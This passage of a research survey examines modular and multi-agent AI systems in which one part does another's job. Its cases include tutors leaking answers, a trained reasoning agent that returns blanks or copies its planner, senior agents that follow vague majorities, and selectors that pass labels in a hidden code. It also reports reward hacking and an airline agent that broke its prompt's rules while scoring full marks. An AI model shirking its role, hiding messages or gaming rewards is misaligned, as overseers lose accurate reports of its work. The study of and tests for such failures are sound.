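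Many of the teachers had little to reveal, because in the main experiments they did not see the correct answer and the problems were hard. On average across all the models, first attempts solved 24% of the mathematics problems and 4% of the language puzzles. Leaks were consistently rarer when teachers had no access to the answer, but the leak rate did not exceed 5% even when they had the answer or the full solution.

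The judge's definition was also narrow. In a conversation about a visual puzzle, a type of problem the leak check did not cover, the teacher told the student exactly how to rotate each of the four parts of the picture, and the student then solved the puzzle. The teacher had revealed the whole rule but not the finished picture, so a judge looking for the final answer might pass it. *EduFair-Bench* would probably count it as a leak of a key intermediate result.

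The language puzzle results raise a similar doubt. In a comparison using only Gemma 4 models, giving the teacher the answer raised the share of puzzles solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. The teachers may have used the answer to find the student's real mistake, as a good teacher should. They may also have given hints that left only one possible answer without stating it, and the judge could have missed such hints.

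Finally, the 5% is a share of replies, not conversations, so it is not directly comparable with the rates for tutors. A student that fails nine times receives nine replies. If each had an independent 5% chance of containing a leak, 37% of such conversations would contain at least one. Most conversations were probably shorter, so the real share of conversations with a leak should be lower.

Developers can also train the student instead of the teacher, so that the teacher cannot learn to leak the solution. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher's weights fixed and gave it the solution or the results of automatic tests. They rewarded the student for solving the problem during the conversation. But the student earns the same reward whether it works out the answer or gets it from the teacher, so training could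 make it better at asking for the solution.

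## Agents that pass work along instead of doing their share

When one module does another's work, the second can return a blank, repeat what it received or approve it without checking, and the final answer may be just as good. Researchers have measured this kind of relaying in two agents trained together on a shared reward, and in off-the-shelf models that had to make decisions based on reports from subordinates.

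Agents can learn during training to leave the work to others. In research on game-playing agents, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their example, two football players are rewarded only for the number of goals their team scores. If one becomes the better scorer, the other's shots do worse on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding under a shared reward as a recurring failure of systems built from language models.

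### A reasoning agent that stops reasoning

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides mathematical problem solving between two agents. A planning agent decides what to do next and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent carries out each instruction and writes the final answer. In the multi-round version, the agents share the same weights and differ only in their instructions. The reward depends on the final answer, and every turn in an exchange gets the same credit.

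Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that after this training the reasoning agent often summarised or copied the planner's message, or returned a blank. In one problem, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed the two Ls but overlooked the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent returned a blank, the planner signalled that the work was finished, and the reasoning agent reported 2,520. The reasoning agent could have found the correct answer, 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, by counting the letters itself.

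The planner had also taken over the calculation, which its instructions did not forbid. Wan and colleagues had guarded against this in their one-round version by deducting a point if the planner's message contained an answer in the box reserved for final answers. The ELLIPSE message would have passed that check because the planner wrote 2,520 without a box.

When a planner solves the problem itself, the other agent may still do some work. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues rewarded the planner when the reasoning agent gave the same answer on repeated attempts, whether or not it was correct. The planner then often wrote out the final answer and the reasoning agent started checking it, so the two had roughly swapped roles. One of the reasoning agent's stock phrases for introducing a check became 30 times as common.

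### Measuring an agent's influence

To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method from *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which steps matter in a model's reasoning. A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. The team blocked all attention to one message, s₁, and compared the model's predictions for the next message, s₂, with and without the block:

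influence of s₁ = D_KL(predictions for s₂ with s₁ visible ‖ predictions for s₂ with s₁ hidden).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. A blank message has almost no influence, and a copied message has little because the planner's original is still visible.

The measure shows whether a message changed what came next, but not whether the change was useful. A reasoning agent could score low after carefully checking a correct plan and writing "agreed", and high after making a confident mistake. *Thought Anchors* also warns that hiding text gives the model input unlike its training data, which may itself disturb the predictions.

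Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

### What happened to the score

Zhang and colleagues report scores on MATH500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Configuration | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agents | 75.0% | 375 |
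| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% | 372 |
| Trained with ReMA, plus a prompt against laziness | 75.6% | 378 |
| Fourth configuration, evidently the team's remedy | 78.4% | 392 |

The score barely changed, with the trained agents solving three fewer of the 500 problems than the untrained ones. The standard error for a score near 75% is about 1.9 points, or 10 problems, so this drop and the small gain from the prompt could both be noise. Training raised the average score over seven test sets from 50.2% to 52.0%, but the same model trained as a single agent reached 55.1%, so the second agent did not help.

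The prompt against laziness included instructions for the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoning agent, and for the reasoning agent never to return a blank. This prompt narrowed the gap in influence between the two agents, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

Another problem is that some of the baseline scores Zhang and colleagues report may not belong to the systems whose influence they measured. Wan and colleagues had already published MATH500 scores of 75.0% for a single model that reasons step by step and 74.4% for the one-round version of ReMA. All seven scores that Zhang and colleagues give for untrained agents match the earlier single-model scores to two decimal places, and four of their seven ReMA scores match those for the one-round version. They probably reused the earlier results, which would make the claim that accuracy held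 while influence fell less secure than the table suggests.

With longer training, the 7-billion-parameter model's reward fell to zero after 150 steps. A 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after only 20. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to laziness. But Wan and colleagues had seen similar collapses, including empty responses after a few turns, under certain limits on the number and length of turns, so laziness may be as much a result of unstable training as a cause of it.

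### Whether shorter exchanges explain the laziness

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of ReMA's training objective, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the exchange. The purpose is to stop long exchanges from dominating. If Z is the update to the weights that a turn would otherwise cause, and T is the number of turns, the actual update is g = Z/T. For a short exchange S and a long exchange L that start the same way and earn the same reward, the sizes of the updates compare as follows:

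|g_S| / |g_L| = (T_L / T_S) × (|Z_S| / |Z_L|).

If the two values of Z are equally large, a turn in a two-turn exchange causes twice the update of a turn in a four-turn exchange. Under the team's theorem, the short exchange has the larger update unless Z is at least T_L/T_S times as large for the long one. They conclude that training favours short exchanges. They also found that exchanges with lazy behaviour had fewer turns on average in the first 20 training steps.

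The algebra is correct, but it gives only the size of an update. The direction depends on whether the exchange did better or worse than the average attempt at the same problem. Training therefore reinforces a short success more strongly than a long one, and it should also discourage a short failure more strongly than a long one. Zhang and colleagues appear to disagree about failures, writing that when both exchanges fail "the shorter one is penalized less".

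Research on a closely related calculation contradicts them. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when the objective divides by response length, short correct responses gain the most and long incorrect ones lose the least. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise notes that this division penalizes shorter incorrect responses more.

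The effects on successes and failures can cancel out. Suppose an agent chooses a short route with probability f and a long one otherwise, and the routes succeed with probabilities p_S and p_L. If training compares each reward with the average, and no other adjustments apply, the average push towards the short route is proportional to

f(1 − f) × (p_S − p_L) × ((1 − f)/T_S + f/T_L).

The last factor is always positive, so the numbers of turns affect the speed of training but not its direction. If both routes succeed equally often, training favors neither on average. The theorem alone therefore does not explain why exchanges would become shorter.

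Short exchanges might succeed more often, perhaps because every extra round is another chance to make a mistake. Alternatively, training might give more weight to successes than to failures. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the two are generally balanced in the standard algorithm, so dividing by length has little effect. In a variant that limits updates for whole responses at once, successes outweigh failures and responses get shorter. The same could happen in ReMA, which applies such limits to whole turns, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

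A lazy exchange can also be longer than one in which both agents do their share. In the ELLIPSE example, the lazy exchange has four messages, including the blank one. The printed exchange in which both agents contribute and reach 1,260 has three.

The shared reward offers a simpler explanation. When the planner already has the right answer, the reasoning agent gets the same reward for a blank output as for a careful check, and any further work risks introducing an error. The reasoning agent may therefore do best by adding nothing, at least on problems that the planner usually solves.

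### The remedy and its parts

The team's remedy, called Dr. MAMR, removes the division by the number of turns and adds two small terms to each turn's credit:

credit = outcome + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart.

The influence term uses an estimate that takes less compute than the original measure. It compares the probability of the next message with and without the current one, then averages the result over messages from all the attempts that have nearly the same meaning, so that the wording of a single message matters less.

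The printed formula for this term seems to have the wrong sign. It takes the log-probability of the next message with the current message hidden and subtracts the log-probability with it visible. If those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, the result is ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.1, so an influential message would lose credit. The sign is probably a misprint, since the reasoning agent's influence rose steadily under Dr. MAMR.

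The restart term applies when the reasoning agent uses a new option to discard its earlier messages and start again. A restart scores 1 if hiding those messages makes a correct final answer more likely or an incorrect one less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases.

To see what each part contributed, the team trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter system, each with one part missing. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four mathematics tests, with the ReMA scores for comparison.

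| System | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| With division by turns restored | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Without the influence term | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |

Some of these differences are tiny. AIME24 has 30 problems, so 20.0% and 13.3% correspond to six and four problems solved. But removing the influence term lowered scores more than restoring the division did on three of the four tests, and by the same amount on the fourth. This is further reason to doubt that the division is the main cause of laziness.

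It is unclear which part kept the reasoning agent working, because no version changes only the division and the team reports scores for these versions but not influence. The full system also had an advantage over ReMA besides its new reward, because it first learned how to restart by training on examples that GPT-4o had helped write. The full system averaged 58.4% over all seven tests, compared with 55.1% for the single trained agent.

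Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring every turn with a separate model that judges mathematical steps. Training collapsed after about 30 training steps, and they attribute the collapse to reward hacking. But the formula as printed adds the judge's score to the ratio between a turn's new and old probabilities, rather than to the turn's reward. That could make training unstable even with a perfect judge.

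### Senior agents that rely on their subordinates

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour in models that had not been trained together. Their benchmark, RI-Bench, puts a language model in a senior role and gives it material from subordinates, which the researchers prepared in advance. As in the evidence-swap test, they change part of this material and see how the output changes. They ran eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, through 12,392 episodes in three settings based on real institutions.

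| Setting | Duty | Change to the material | Failure | Average rate (range across models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review at a machine learning conference | Weigh arguments instead of counting votes | Three vague reviews oppose the paper's real outcome and one detailed review supports it | The decision follows the vague majority | 48% (20% to 71%) |
| US Supreme Court | Check lawyers' statements against the record | One side's argument contains a false procedural fact | The ruling repeats the error | 2.9% (about 0% to 7%) |
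| UK parliamentary inquiry | Report evidence with its stated limits | One claim from each of two witnesses carries two limitations | The report cites the claim without either limitation | 47% (20% to 65%) |

The peer review and parliamentary rates come from runs with a plain prompt that gives only the post and the task. The 2.9% rate also includes runs with a longer prompt that lists the duties of the post. The agents could open and search every file in a case, and in the median episode they opened all of them, so unread files explain little of these rates.

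The peer review test used 118 papers that the conference had accepted or rejected. In the control version, three detailed reviews supported the real decision and one vague review opposed it. The models sided with the majority 99% of the time, with GLM-5.3 doing so for every paper and Claude Opus 5 for 98%. When the majority was vague and opposed the real decision, GLM-5.3 followed it for 71% of the papers and Claude Opus 5 for 20%, a difference that a developer could not have predicted from the control results alone.

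The 48% average overstates the majority's influence, because a model might have reached the same decision without any reviews. When the models saw only the paper, they disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time, so the vague majority accounts for about 17 percentage points on average, with none for Claude Opus 5 and 47 for GLM-5.3. Removing all numerical scores from the reviews lowered the average by only 3 points, so the models were responding mainly to the text. In a smaller test, the models followed a two-to-one majority in 28% of cases and a four-to-one majority in 62%.

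Following a majority can be reasonable, since three sceptical reviewers are some evidence against a paper even if they write vaguely. In a pilot check of four papers, two human experts found the lone reviewer's individual points accurate more often than a majority reviewer's. But one expert judged the majority side better grounded on all four papers, and the other on three. The real decisions are also an imperfect standard of quality.

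The clearest sign of relaying comes from a second stage, in which a program chair received the area chair's recommendation, along with the paper and reviews, and made the final decision. With the vague majority and the plain prompt, the program chair agreed with the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Even when instructed to override recommendations based only on vote counts, it agreed in 891 of 939. But the same model played both roles, so some of this agreement may come from it reaching the same judgement twice.

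The low error rate in the court setting is encouraging, but the task made it easy to check the record. The instructions told the judge agent to begin with the procedural history, including the lower court's decision, and most of the planted errors were in that history. The models may also have memorized the cases. The true error rate could be even lower, because human raters, by majority vote, confirmed only 5 of 15 sampled rulings that the automatic grader had marked as repeating the error.

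In the parliamentary setting, a witness might say that a finding came from a small sample and covered only one region. A report that drops both limits presents the finding as an unconditional fact. The measure of this failure is lenient in one way, because a report that keeps either limit passes. The exact rates are very uncertain. On the same sample of reports, three human raters put the share of cited claims that had lost both limits at between 14% and 85%. Xie and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare models and prompts, not as absolute figures.

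### What happens when the prompt states the duty

For example, the longer prompt included instructions for the area chair to judge arguments by their evidence instead of counting votes, and for the committee chair to distinguish uncertain evidence from established findings.

| Average over eight models | Plain prompt | Prompt with duties |
|---|---|---|
| Decision follows the vague majority | 48% | 28% |
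| Decision follows the detailed majority (control) | 99% | 91% |
| Ruling repeats the false fact | 3% | 3% |
| Ruling openly corrects the false fact | 9% | 25% |
| Cited claim loses both limitations | 47% | 33% |

The prompt helped, but some of the improvement in peer review may come from a general distrust of majorities. With the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as chair, followed the vague majority 36% of the time instead of 50%, but its agreement with the detailed majority also fell, from 97% to 83%. If it had only become better at weighing arguments, its agreement with the detailed majority should not have fallen so much.

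The parliamentary improvement is harder to dismiss. The prompt led models to cite more claims, which could have changed the average. To account for this, the researchers compared 723 claims that the same model cited under both prompts. The share of these without either limitation fell from 46% to 33%. The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5 stayed at 20%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B went from 60% to 61%.

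The plain prompt named the model's role but did not tell it to discount vague reviews or preserve limitations. A model that fails to do either under that prompt breaks institutional rules that the designer left it to infer, which is a less clear role violation than ignoring a duty stated in the prompt.

### Laziness from training and failures in released models

ReMA's reasoning agent contributed before training but largely stopped during it. A developer could catch this by measuring the agent's influence at intervals during training, and could then change the reward or stop training early. RI-Bench tested models as released, not earlier versions, so it does not show how their behavior arose. A developer who builds on a released model can test it before use, rewrite its instructions or choose another. General ability is an unreliable guide for choosing a model. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the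 eight models on an independent capability index but had the worst average over the three RI-Bench measures under the plain prompt.

RI-Bench also lacks a comparison without a hierarchy. A model might drop caveats from any long document it summarises, whether or not the writer is its subordinate. Presenting the same texts to the models as ordinary sources would test this.

If training continues on a reward that favors laziness, the model can learn to ignore an instruction against it, much as the decomposer that Cao and colleagues trained came to ignore its ban on writing answers into sub-questions. A released model's weights stay fixed, so it won't learn to ignore the instruction this way, and the developer can measure once how much the instruction helps. That measurement has to include ordinary cases, because the prompt that made chairs resist vague majorities also made them reject some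 well-argued ones.

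## The same failure in earlier modular networks and text classifiers

Researchers found role violations in modular systems before developers built them from large language models. In neural module networks, one module did another's step while the final answer stayed correct. In text classifiers that first select the relevant words, the selecting module could encode the answer in its choice of words. Developers usually trained the parts of these systems together on the final answer, so, as in outcome-only training, the training signal did not measure whether each module kept to its role.

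### How "find" came to do the work of "filter"

A neural module network turns a question or statement into a short program and runs it, using a small neural network for most steps. To count the black dogs in a picture, the program is

count(filter[black](find[dogs])).

The program runs from the innermost module outward. Another model has already drawn boxes around the objects in the picture. The find module marks the dogs, filter keeps only the black ones, and count returns how many are left. Find and filter each give every box a probability of belonging in their output.

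Suppose the picture shows three dogs, two of them black. If `find` marks all three, `filter` removes the one that isn't black and `count` returns 2. If `find` marks only the black ones, `filter` can pass them on unchanged and `count` still returns 2. Training on the answer alone rewards both equally.

The find module can learn this shortcut because it receives the word "dogs" as numbers that a language model has computed from the whole sentence. Those numbers can also encode that the dogs should be black.

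*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the statement "All the dogs are black". The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks that the two numbers are equal. For a picture with two dogs, only one of them black, the network correctly answered "false", but its find module had missed one of the dogs. The paper attributes this to find taking over the work of the filter module. At least one later module must also have departed from its role, because if find had marked only the black dog and the later modules had worked as intended, both counts would have been 1 and the answer would have been "true".

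### Checking each module's output

Subramanian and colleagues measured module-wise faithfulness, meaning how closely each module's output matches what a person would expect from its role. Most earlier work had judged modules by looking at a few examples. Experts marked the correct image regions for steps such as find and filter in 536 examples from NLVR2, a set of true-or-false statements about pairs of images. The team also marked the correct words for each step in 215 questions from DROP, which asks about text passages and requires steps such as counting and sorting.

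For images, the faithfulness score is F1, which combines the share of a module's marked boxes that are correct with the share of the correct objects that it marked. A perfect score is 1, but the best possible average with the available boxes was 0.89. The team gave the image system the correct program for every statement, so a bad program cannot explain a low score.

| Image system | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
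|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | not applicable |
| Count module can see image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| As above, and each module sees only its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| As above, with find and filter pretrained on labelled boxes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular system was the least faithful. A developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen it.

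Low faithfulness does not always mean a role violation. The find module scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins, probably an ordinary error caused by having seldom seen one. The comparison between counting modules is better evidence of a role violation, since those systems differed only in that module. Even there, the gap in faithfulness appears only when precision and recall are combined for each example. Averaged separately, they were both 0.39 with the flexible counting module, and 0.37 and 0.39 with the one that allows for overlaps. This is possibly because, with the flexible counter, the other modules often marked nearly every box or nearly none, which scores well on one measure and badly on the other.

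### Why a simpler counting module kept the others to their jobs

The flexible counting module receives a weighted sum of the image features in the boxes. It has enough capacity to learn what to count on its own, so the find and filter modules don't have to produce sensible probabilities. In one published example, find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but count still returned the correct answer, three.

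The simplest counting module has no trainable parameters and cannot see the image. With pᵢ as the probability for box i, it returns

count = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The counting module can return 2 only if the probabilities add up to 2. If the total is wrong, training can adjust only the modules that supplied the probabilities. The wrong box cannot be identified from a single total, but over many pictures those modules can most reliably get the totals right by marking the right objects.

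This module counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one whole object. The third design uses fewer than 300 parameters to correct for these errors, still without access to the image. It recovered 1.2 points of accuracy at the same average faithfulness.

Restricting count stops it from doing the work of find and filter, but find can still do the work of filter. In the picture with three dogs, the total is 2 whether find or filter picks out the black ones. To prevent this, the team gave each module only its own words, so find[dogs] no longer had access to "black". The find module's score rose from 0.31 to 0.38, while filter's hardly changed, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

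The DROP results suggest two other ways that the choice of modules affects what each module does. Faithfulness is measured here by cross-entropy, which is lower when a module puts more probability on the correct words. Adding a module that could answer directly from the passage raised the system's performance from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened faithfulness from 6.9 to 9.5. Removing the sorting and comparison modules from the most faithful version also worsened its faithfulness, from 6.5 to 8.4. To find the longest touchdown in a report of a football match, for example, the find module should mark every touchdown and a sorting module should choose the longest. Without the sorting module, the find module has to choose the longest itself.

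More faithful modules did not always generalize better to new kinds of program. On images, the least faithful system tended to do best. On text, the team trained the system on questions about maximums and tested it on minimums. Extra training on the modules' own outputs raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3, but the additional information in the training data may explain part of that gain.

### What became of module networks

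*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021), a review of such systems, describes a trade-off. Restricted modules can learn less, and supervising each module's outputs requires more annotation. The review also covers CLOSURE, a test that rearranges trained modules to answer new types of question. One well-known design failed it even when given the correct programs, so its modules had probably learned to work only in familiar combinations. A design that passed less information between modules was almost perfect on all but one type of question. Berlot-Attwell points out that the two designs also differed in other ways, so passing less information may not fully explain the better result.

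A stricter option is to write most of the steps as fixed code. Those steps then always do what their names suggest, but they cannot learn.

Other developers stopped training the modules together. Ge et al. (2023), in *Recursive Visual Programming*, note that module networks proved hard to train on real-world data, particularly when each module's output had to be interpretable. In *Visual Programming* (2022), a language model writes a program that calls already trained vision models. Because these models are not trained together, there is no training pressure for one to take over another's work.

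### A selector that sends the answer in code

The second case is rationale extraction, a way to build text classifiers that provide explanations for their decisions. A selector picks a small part of a text, called the rationale, and a predictor classifies the text from that part alone. In a beer review, the selector might pick "thick lacing", and the predictor might then classify the reviewer's opinion of the beer's appearance as positive. Because the predictor uses only the rationale, the rationale looks like a trustworthy explanation of the decision.

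*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) showed why the rationale may explain nothing. A capable selector can work out the label from the full text, then pick the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor receives blanks in place of the other words, so it can read the label from the position of the selected word, whatever the word is. Accuracy is perfect and the rationale is as short as possible. In a similar example from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the selector picks a comma for one class and a full stop for the other.

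Such a code can carry any of D messages if it picks one of D positions, or any of 2ᴰ if it can pick any subset. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that a code can be the best solution. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many positions as classes, and each selection is penalized, then a jointly trained pair does best by selecting at most one position.

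They also showed the problem with 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The selector could pick only one pixel, yet the predictor named the correct digit 96.0% of the time. They then gave the same pixels to a separate evaluator that had learned to recognise digits from random sets of pixels, so it could not have learned the code. The evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

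Yu and colleagues found a less clear-cut case in real beer reviews. They trained the original rationale extraction design, which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016, and its selector tended to pick colour words such as "dark-brown/black". Most of the reviews began with the beer's colour, so the selector could have used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. If it did, the signal was imperfect, because the predictor reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. Some colours may also be real evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

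### Checking the words that the selector left out

A selector that uses a code leaves the real evidence behind. Yu and colleagues therefore required that the unselected words should not predict the label well. With Y as the label, R as the selected words and Rᶜ as the rest, the condition is

H(Y given Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y given R) + h.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and h is a margin the designer chooses. The label must be harder to predict from the unselected words than from the selected ones.

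To enforce this, the team added a third model that learns to predict the label from the unselected words. If L_p is the predictor's error and L_c the third model's error, the selector pays a penalty of

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0).

With invented values of 0.3 for L_p and 0.5 for h, the penalty is 0.4 when L_c is 0.4 and falls to zero once L_c reaches 0.8. The selector can lower the penalty by moving evidence from the unselected words into its selection.

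The team tested the third model with its original selector and with one that also received a label, which a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. The label makes it easier for the selector to look for the right evidence, but it is also the information that a code would carry. The table shows results for short reviews of a beer's appearance, with about eight words selected from each.

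| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Picks words at random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original design, with the third model | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Receives a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Receives a predicted label, with the third model | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A classifier that read the full text reached 87.1% accuracy. The selector with the predicted label almost matched this, yet the words it left unselected contained more evidence than those left by a random selection. This strongly suggests that the selector was using a code, which could not be detected from accuracy alone. Adding the third model lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and made the unselected words much less informative. On longer reviews, it also increased the share of selected words that human annotators had marked as relevant, from 68% to 86%.

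For the original selector, the third model changed both figures by only about 1.5 points. The condition was also far from fully met, since a classifier with no words scored about 51%. Some evidence would be left over even without a code, because a review often repeats the same opinion and a selector limited to eight words cannot take all of it. On a task of matching questions from a computer help forum, the unselected words remained almost as useful as the selected ones even with the third model. A high score from unselected text is therefore a warning sign of a code but doesn't prove there is one.

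### What later work found about the check

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) later compared the third model with the plain design and reported results less favourable to the third model. It again used F1, here out of 100, to measure how well the selected words overlapped with those that people had marked.

| Data | Plain design | With the third model |
|---|---|---|
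| Beer reviews, appearance | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| Beer reviews, aroma | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Beer reviews, palate | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| Film reviews | 24.1 | 28.0 |

The paper attributes many poor selections to another problem, interlocking. The predictor trains only on the words it receives, so it learns to use those words but not others. If the selector starts with poor choices, switching to better ones initially increases the error, so both modules get stuck, even if no code has formed between them.

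Such failures can be almost invisible in accuracy scores. *FR* (2022) deliberately started the selector from increasingly skewed settings. From the mildest skew to the most severe, the plain design's overlap with human choices fell from 43.9 to 8.8, while its accuracy went from 87.2% to 87.6%. When the selector and predictor shared a text encoder, the overlap fell only from 59.6 to 51.0.

Jethani and colleagues proposed training the predictor separately, on random selections, so that it could not learn a code from the selector. On the digits, this gave 93.8% accuracy, and the independent evaluator scored 86.7% on the same selections. Two radiologists who compared explanations for 50 chest X-rays ranked this method first almost every time.

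Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) explain in *Hide&Seek* that the drawback of separate training is that the predictor must handle any of the 2ᵈ possible selections of d features. They kept joint training but replaced unselected features with values drawn at random from the data, instead of a fixed value such as zero, so the predictor cannot easily tell which features the selector removed. This rules out a code only if the random values fit plausibly with the selected ones. They used a simpler version that draws each feature independently, and they report no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. This version would probably work less well for text, where a random word seldom fits its sentence.

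Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, showed that a predictor can easily learn from meaningless selections. They trained a selector to pick 10% of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. The first predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it had mostly memorised accidental patterns. During training, such a predictor can still reward a selector for choosing useless words.

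To test for this, they trained an attacker to select words that make the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as positive, the attacker can select one from a negative review, and the predictor will label the review positive. The attacks often succeeded against ordinary predictors. After they trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, the success rate fell to about 50%, which is chance with two labels.

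More capable models have not removed the problem. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) notes that rewarding informative selections does not prevent a code if both modules are powerful enough to develop one. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* that replacing a small network with BERT, a pretrained language model, lowered the overlap with human choices from 41.8 to 32.0. They attribute the drop mainly to BERT's tendency to represent all the words in a text similarly, which makes relevant words harder to pick out, so greater capacity for codes may be only part of the reason.

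### What changes when modules exchange ordinary language

A selector can send only words from the text, whereas a language model can write almost anything to the next module. The decomposer that Cao and colleagues trained could name Pecos County in its sub-question. Because the solver could already process English, the two modules didn't need to develop a code, and a person can see the leak by reading the sub-question.

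Modules can still pass coded messages in ordinary language. If a decomposer writes three sub-questions and has two natural phrasings for each, its choice of phrasing can send any of 2³ = 8 messages without mentioning the answer, so a search for the answer's text would miss the code. The solver would have to learn the code, so the risk is greatest when developers train both modules together.

The check on unselected text does not directly apply to a decomposer, because a decomposer writes new sub-questions and leaves no unselected text to test. Restricting a module's inputs transfers better. A decomposer that never receives the passages cannot copy Pecos County from them. But a language model may have memorized the answer, even if the designer withholds every document. The counting module avoided this problem because it only added up probabilities and had no knowledge of its own. Reducing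 the language model's capacity would limit the problem, but it would also weaken the general ability for which the designer chose a language model.

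## Tests that show whether a module does its job

A designer who leaves a language model's general abilities intact has to test whether the model uses them to do other modules' work. The tests differ in what the tester changes or reads: the module's input, the message it passes on, the module next to it, or the computation inside it.

| What the tester changes or reads | Access needed | Catches | Misses |
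|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Control over what the module receives | A module that ignores its input | A module that uses its input to do extra work |
| Output message | A log of messages between modules | Leaked answers, blanks and copies | Paraphrases, codes, and memory that agrees with the documents |
| Neighbouring module | A way to run the system with a substitute | Work that has moved from one module to another | Leaked intermediate answers, unless the tester replaces one step at a time |
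| Internal computation | Model weights, or at least token probabilities | A message with no effect on the next one | Whether the effect was useful |

### Changing the input

The tester writes down how the output should change, then runs the module twice on the same item, once with the normal input and once with an altered one. In the evidence-swap test the answer should flip, and with random passages the reader should decline to answer. To test a reviewer, the tester can plant a known error in a draft. A reviewer that approves everything will return the draft with the error still in it. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which tests whether agents follow instructions about process, uses planted errors to verify that an agent did the work it reports.

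These tests work through an API if the team assembles the module's prompt itself. They show whether the output depends on the input, but not how the module uses the input. Removing the passages therefore could not distinguish Cao and colleagues' leaking decomposer from the constrained one.

### Reading the messages

The simplest way to test a message is to search its text for the correct answer, which is how the insertion rate works. The log should come from the software that runs the modules because, as *The Compliance Gap* points out, an agent's own account of its work comes from the same model that is being tested.

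A tester can also check messages against the module's instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's prompt and then judge a log of the agent's run against them. In one run, an airline agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings and received full marks from the benchmark. AgentPex had extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps. But it found four messages that combined a tool call with text for the customer, which the prompt forbade, and four minor style faults. The agent also didn't check that the cancellations had gone through, which was a step in the plan AgentPex had predicted for the task.

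AgentPex extracts only rules that the prompt states explicitly. It should therefore find the rule in Cao and colleagues' instructions that bans writing answers into sub-questions. It would probably pass the planner in the ELLIPSE example, because the planner's instructions did not forbid it to do the calculation.

Inspecting messages is also a poor test of whether a reader uses its passages. If the passages place both mountains in California, the answer "yes" looks the same whether the reader took it from the passages or from memory.

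### The substitution test

A tester can check whether a decomposer does the solver's work by replacing the solver with something that cannot solve the problems, such as a program that returns a name or number from the last sub-question, or a small model told to give an answer only if the text states it. The substitute receives only the sub-questions. If the system still scores well, the answers must have been in the sub-questions.

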